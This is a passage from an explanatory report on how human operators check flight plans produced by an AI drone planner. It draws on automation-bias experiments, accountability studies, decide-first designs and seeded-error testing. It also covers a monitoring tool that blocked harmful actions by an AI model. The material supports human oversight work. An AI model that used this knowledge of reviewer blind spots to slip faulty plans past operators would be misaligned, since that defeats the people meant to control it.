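The volunteers always saw correct consequence statements. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 harmful situations and raised five false alerts in 120 harmless ones. If reviewers rejected 75.8% of the harmful requests that the software described correctly and none of the others, they would reject about 68% of harmful requests, no more than with the log. They would probably catch some of the others from the record of events, but a reassuring summary might stop them from checking it.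 Hossain and colleagues say a study with deliberately wrong summaries is a necessary next step.

The monitor also worked without a reviewer. When it blocked suspicious actions by itself, one model carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. This raises doubts about any consequence screen, because software that can work out that a path runs 5 m underground can also refuse the plan, and asking an operator to notice the number adds nothing.

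A consequence statement is more useful for effects that software can calculate but not judge. For example, software can calculate that the camera will face away from the pasture or that the drone will pass 8 m from a house, but only the operator knows whether the pasture needs to be in view or whose house it is.

### A preview for the pasture

For the 60 m square, the experiments and the worked example support a fairly short preview. Software would first reject any path that goes below a minimum height. The operator would then see their own request, a sentence generated from the mission file with the drone's final state, a map with the launch point and a scale, and the altitude profile. For the plan with reversed corners, the sentence might be "Turns left at each corner; the camera faces away from the square."

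Some parts of this design have more support than others.

| Part of the preview | What is tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's request, word for word | Both of the better screens in Hossain and colleagues' study had it | That it helps by itself |
| Summary generated from the mission file | Nobody has compared it with a summary by the language model | That operators would notice 18 m or "turning left" |
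| Combined effect of several settings | Volunteers approved fewer harmful office requests, with an uncertain gain over a log | That the gain carries over to altitude and terrain |
| Altitude profile next to the map | Software found more faults with two kinds of evidence than with one | That people would too |
| Specific doubts, such as about terrain data | Participants rejected 81% of wrong plans instead of 67% | That a language model can identify its own doubts |
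| The model's reasons for the plan | Results conflict, and some people checked less | That leaving them behind a click does no harm |

Statements of uncertainty are probably the hardest part of a summary to produce. In the Mercado experiment, they were accurate by design. A planner can state the accuracy of its terrain data if the supplier publishes it, and it can report that it had to choose between two places with the same name. It can't list an assumption it hasn't detected, such as reading meters as feet. The operator could still catch that error from the sentence with the 18 m sides.

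## Which approval procedures lead to better checking?

A good preview doesn't help an operator who clicks "confirm" without reading it. A company can try to prevent this by adding a second reviewer, a reminder on the screen, or a duty to explain each decision. Researchers have tested most of these measures, usually on students, and several obvious ones had no effect.

### A second person, a reminder or a warning

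After her experiment with the unreliable monitor, Skitka ran a second one with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The monitor again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Each student or pair received one of three kinds of training:

- The first group learned that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map.
- The second group learned that they must check every instruction.
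- The third group also had to check, and heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids. The researchers explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Must check | 3.31 | 45% |
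| Must check, with the two errors explained | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the training made a difference. Skitka reports that the third group did better than both others, but a rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that its lead over the second group could be due to chance. Its lead over the first group is less likely to be. Participants did the task soon after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last a month.

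The training didn't reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version, reports the same split. One likely reason is that a trained person can check a wrong instruction but gets no cue when the monitor is silent. Similar training might lead a drone operator to question a planned altitude, but not to look for a power line missing from the plan. A fixed checklist item such as "look along the route for wires" would provide that cue.

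The word "Verify" made no difference, perhaps because it appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions. A notice saying "Please review this plan carefully" at the top of every drone preview would have the same weakness.

Surprisingly, pairs did no better than people working alone. On average, participants followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If both members of a pair had checked independently, and one objection had been enough to reject an instruction, they would have followed only about 29% (0.54 × 0.54). But the two shared a screen, only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. People also often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. For this reason, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) suggests involving as few people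 as possible in a decision.

A second reviewer might still help with drone plans if that person had no other task and didn't know the first reviewer's decision. Skitka's pairs didn't work this way, so the experiment doesn't rule out this benefit. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of faulty plans would together catch 84%, but if each rejected 10% of sound plans, they would together reject 19%.

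### Answering for the decision

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility in an experiment where participants used software recommendations to choose job applicants. Participants who read that the system could make errors checked its information more thoroughly than those who read only general information, but participants who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this was a correlation.

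A checkbox that reads "I accept responsibility for this flight" is likely to be just as weak. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, being prepared to explain one's actions to somebody. An operator can tick the box without expecting anyone to ask for an explanation.

Results have been better in experiments where people did expect to explain themselves. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. Cummings reports that they made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. The effect depended on what students were accountable for, with errors falling when it was accuracy or overall performance. A drone company that judges its operators only by flights per day makes them accountable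 for speed instead.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who received a false fire warning didn't respond to imposed accountability the way students did. Pilots may already feel accountable on every flight, which would leave less room for improvement. If so, licensed drone operators might also gain less from imposed accountability than students do.

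Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability with automation, and in both a researcher was present as an authority figure. He then tested 40 people who played a computer game with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game didn't test whether participants caught errors, and nobody seems to know how long such effects last.

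A company could apply the idea by asking operators to explain a few randomly chosen plans each week. The best time to ask is before takeoff, while the preview is still open and the operator doesn't have to rely on memory. "Show me where you confirmed the height above the trees" is harder to answer from false memory than "Did you check the altitude?"

### Deciding before seeing the answer

When pilots in Layton's study saw the computer's route before working out their own, they thought less about where the storms might go. A confirmation step could therefore ask for the operator's decision before showing the model's plan, or at least delay showing the plan.

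*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 participants made decisions with help from software. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the software's suggestion, ask for the suggestion or wait for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

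Deciding before seeing the model's plan is harder with a drone mission than with a choice between two answers. An operator who had to draw the whole route would no longer need the planner. Before showing the preview, a simpler version would ask the operator to mark the target with a pin and enter the maximum height above the ground and the expected flight time. For the bridge, the operator might place the pin on the west bank and enter 60 m and five minutes. Software could then compare these entries with the mission file and display any differences.

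The order matters because an operator who fills in the height while looking at the preview will probably copy it from there. If the operator enters the facts before seeing the preview, those facts are an independent record of the request, and the mission file doesn't contain one. But the operator can still enter a wrong number, and three facts don't cover faults such as a missing landing. Nobody appears to have tested this version of the procedure with drone plans.

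### Does military training help?

People can still follow wrong advice after making their own decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Both groups were about 22 years old and had attended university. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the shapes of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from software or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

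The public followed wrong advice from the software in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but these percentages appear to be based on all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants, the public changed their answer to match the advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

Even these rates understate how often people with a right answer switched to follow wrong advice. There were only two possible answers, so anyone whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and didn't count as following it. In practice rounds without a time limit, the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%. If they did equally well in the real rounds, wrong advice changed about 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'.

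The cadets' advantage has another possible explanation. The public did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, and a person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

Military training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but comparing cadets with the public can't show this. The cadets had chosen a military career, more of them had studied science or engineering, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. They also took it in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Knowledge of artificial intelligence didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

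Cadets took testing into account, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). A drone company could tell its operators which kinds of mission it has tested the planner on, but people without relevant training may ignore this information.

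The study is less useful for measuring false rejections. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. Since the advice was right in about half of the trials, this would mean that people rejected roughly 90% of the right advice. The figure probably includes trials in which people had already answered correctly and so had no reason to change their answer.

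### When faults become rare

A planner that makes fewer mistakes gives its operator less practice at finding them. If one plan in 500 is faulty and an operator reviews five a day, a faulty plan will come up about once every 100 working days.

Experiments on visual search show that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

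Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an automated aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes its author's research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system was later wrong, people were less able to detect even obvious errors.

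In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the monitor gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). This doesn't show that a low opinion of an aid protects people, because the cause could run the other way. Students who noticed more wrong instructions would naturally report more of them.

A better planner is usually still safer overall, as in the earlier example where the share of faulty plans fell from 10% to 1%. The danger is assuming that the reviewer's detection rate stays the same. A company might allow flights over a crowded street because it counts on both the planner and the reviewer to prevent faulty plans, when in practice it has only the planner.

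### What software should reject first

The same reasoning applies when software rejects rule violations before a person sees the plan. Let s be the share of faulty plans that the software stops, d the reviewer's detection rate without the software, and d′ the rate for the faults that remain. The combination lets fewer faults through than the reviewer alone if

(1 − s)(1 − d′) < 1 − d.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of faulty plans. If software first stops 70% of them, at most 30% get through, so the combination is better even if the reviewer stops paying attention. If the software stops only 30%, the reviewer must catch at least 43% of the rest for the combination to do as well as the reviewer alone. The reviewer may not manage that, because the remaining faults are rarer and harder to see.

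This favors letting software enforce every rule it can calculate, such as a battery reserve. But an operator who never sees the rejected plans may come to think the planner makes no mistakes, so the software could display a count, such as "6 of the last 100 plans rejected for altitude". Whether a count would keep operators alert is untested, but a warning about system errors did make Kupfer's participants check more.

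### How often to ask

In *Avoiding Traps* (2021), NASA psychologist Barshi describes how a safety check can turn into a ritual. He discusses reports of pilots who answered "set" when the co-pilot read out "flaps" from the checklist, although the flaps weren't set. They had repeated the exchange so often that they no longer connected the words with the lever. The article is a commentary on incident reports, not an experiment, but Barshi adds that NASA's eye-tracking studies found that pilots don't always look, and sometimes see what they expect instead of what is there.

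Drone operators could form the same habit quickly. Suppose an operator reviews 20 plans a day and must click to accept each one three times. If one plan in 100 is faulty, the operator clicks 300 times for every faulty plan. Requiring one acceptance per plan would cut that to 100 clicks, though no experiment has established a safe ratio. Asking less often didn't help by itself in Yan's permission study, where people who judged ten actions approved slightly more of the excessive ones than people who judged all 18.

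The content of approval requests probably matters as well as their frequency. A sensible rule is to request approval once for the complete mission file, and again whenever the planner changes the route, altitude or landing point. Each later request should show the change against the approved plan, so that the operator doesn't have to reread the same 20 items. A note in the log is enough for a change that only shortens a pause at a waypoint from five seconds to four.

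Interruptions also cause checking errors. Barshi explains that a pilot who turns away to answer a radio call may return to the wrong line of a checklist, or remember a check from an earlier flight as if it had just happened. A drone operator who has reviewed four similar roofs in a morning could easily confuse the third with the fourth. If the operator leaves the preview for several minutes, the software can clear any ticked items and restart the review. This takes perhaps another minute and prevents the operator from approving a plan after only a partial review.

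### Measuring the detection rate

Everything above depends on numbers from other people's experiments, but a company can measure its own operators' detection rate by deliberately putting errors into some flight plans. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

The software would take a sound plan and introduce one fault, such as a wrong altitude reference, then draw the preview from the changed file. The operator would review it like any other plan. Whatever the operator decided, the software would block the upload, reveal the fault and return the sound plan for a normal review. The company would record how many of the altered plans the operator rejected or corrected, and how many ordinary sound plans the operator rejected.

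A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If an operator misses a share m of faulty plans, the chance of catching all n seeded ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n.

An operator who catches all 30 seeded errors could still be missing about 10% of faulty plans. With three misses in 30, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. The table gives the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score, and how long one operator would need to encounter that many seeded errors if the software changed one plan in 50 and the operator reviewed five plans a day.

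| Seeded errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 300 |
| 60 | 5% | 600 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 |

Three hundred working days is more than a year. Putting a fault in one plan in ten would cut this to 60 days, but faults that frequent would probably make the operator search harder than on ordinary flights.

This side effect can also be a benefit. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. A company could give operators a weekly ten-minute practice session with several faulty plans, and use the rare seeded errors in daily work only for measurement. The visual-search result makes this worth trying, though checking a flight plan takes more reasoning than searching a picture.

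Pooling results across operators gives an answer sooner. Ten operators who each review plans containing three seeded errors provide 30 test cases in about 30 working days, but the result describes only the team. Three errors are too few to judge one operator, because someone who misses half of all faults still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

The choice of faults matters just as much. If the 30 seeded errors consist of five each of six kinds, catching all five wrong altitude references shows only that the miss rate for that fault is probably below 45%. A company should copy faults that its planner has made. If all 30 errors were obviously misplaced waypoints, operators would probably catch them, and the company would learn nothing about how well they check altitudes.

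At two minutes per review, 30 seeded plans take an hour, which costs $36 at the rate used earlier. A more serious concern is that a software bug could send a deliberately faulty plan to a drone. The seeding tool should therefore have no connection to the upload function, and the drone should accept only files that carry a mark the tool can't produce.

Seeding also affects how operators see the planner and their employer. Operators who keep finding planted faults may start to reject sound plans, so the company has to count false rejections too. They may also feel that the company is trying to catch them out, especially if a missed fault leads to a reprimand. Telling them in advance that some plans will contain planted faults reduces the surprise without revealing which plans. Managers can also use the results to discuss how well a particular operator checks, which accidents are too rare to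 show.
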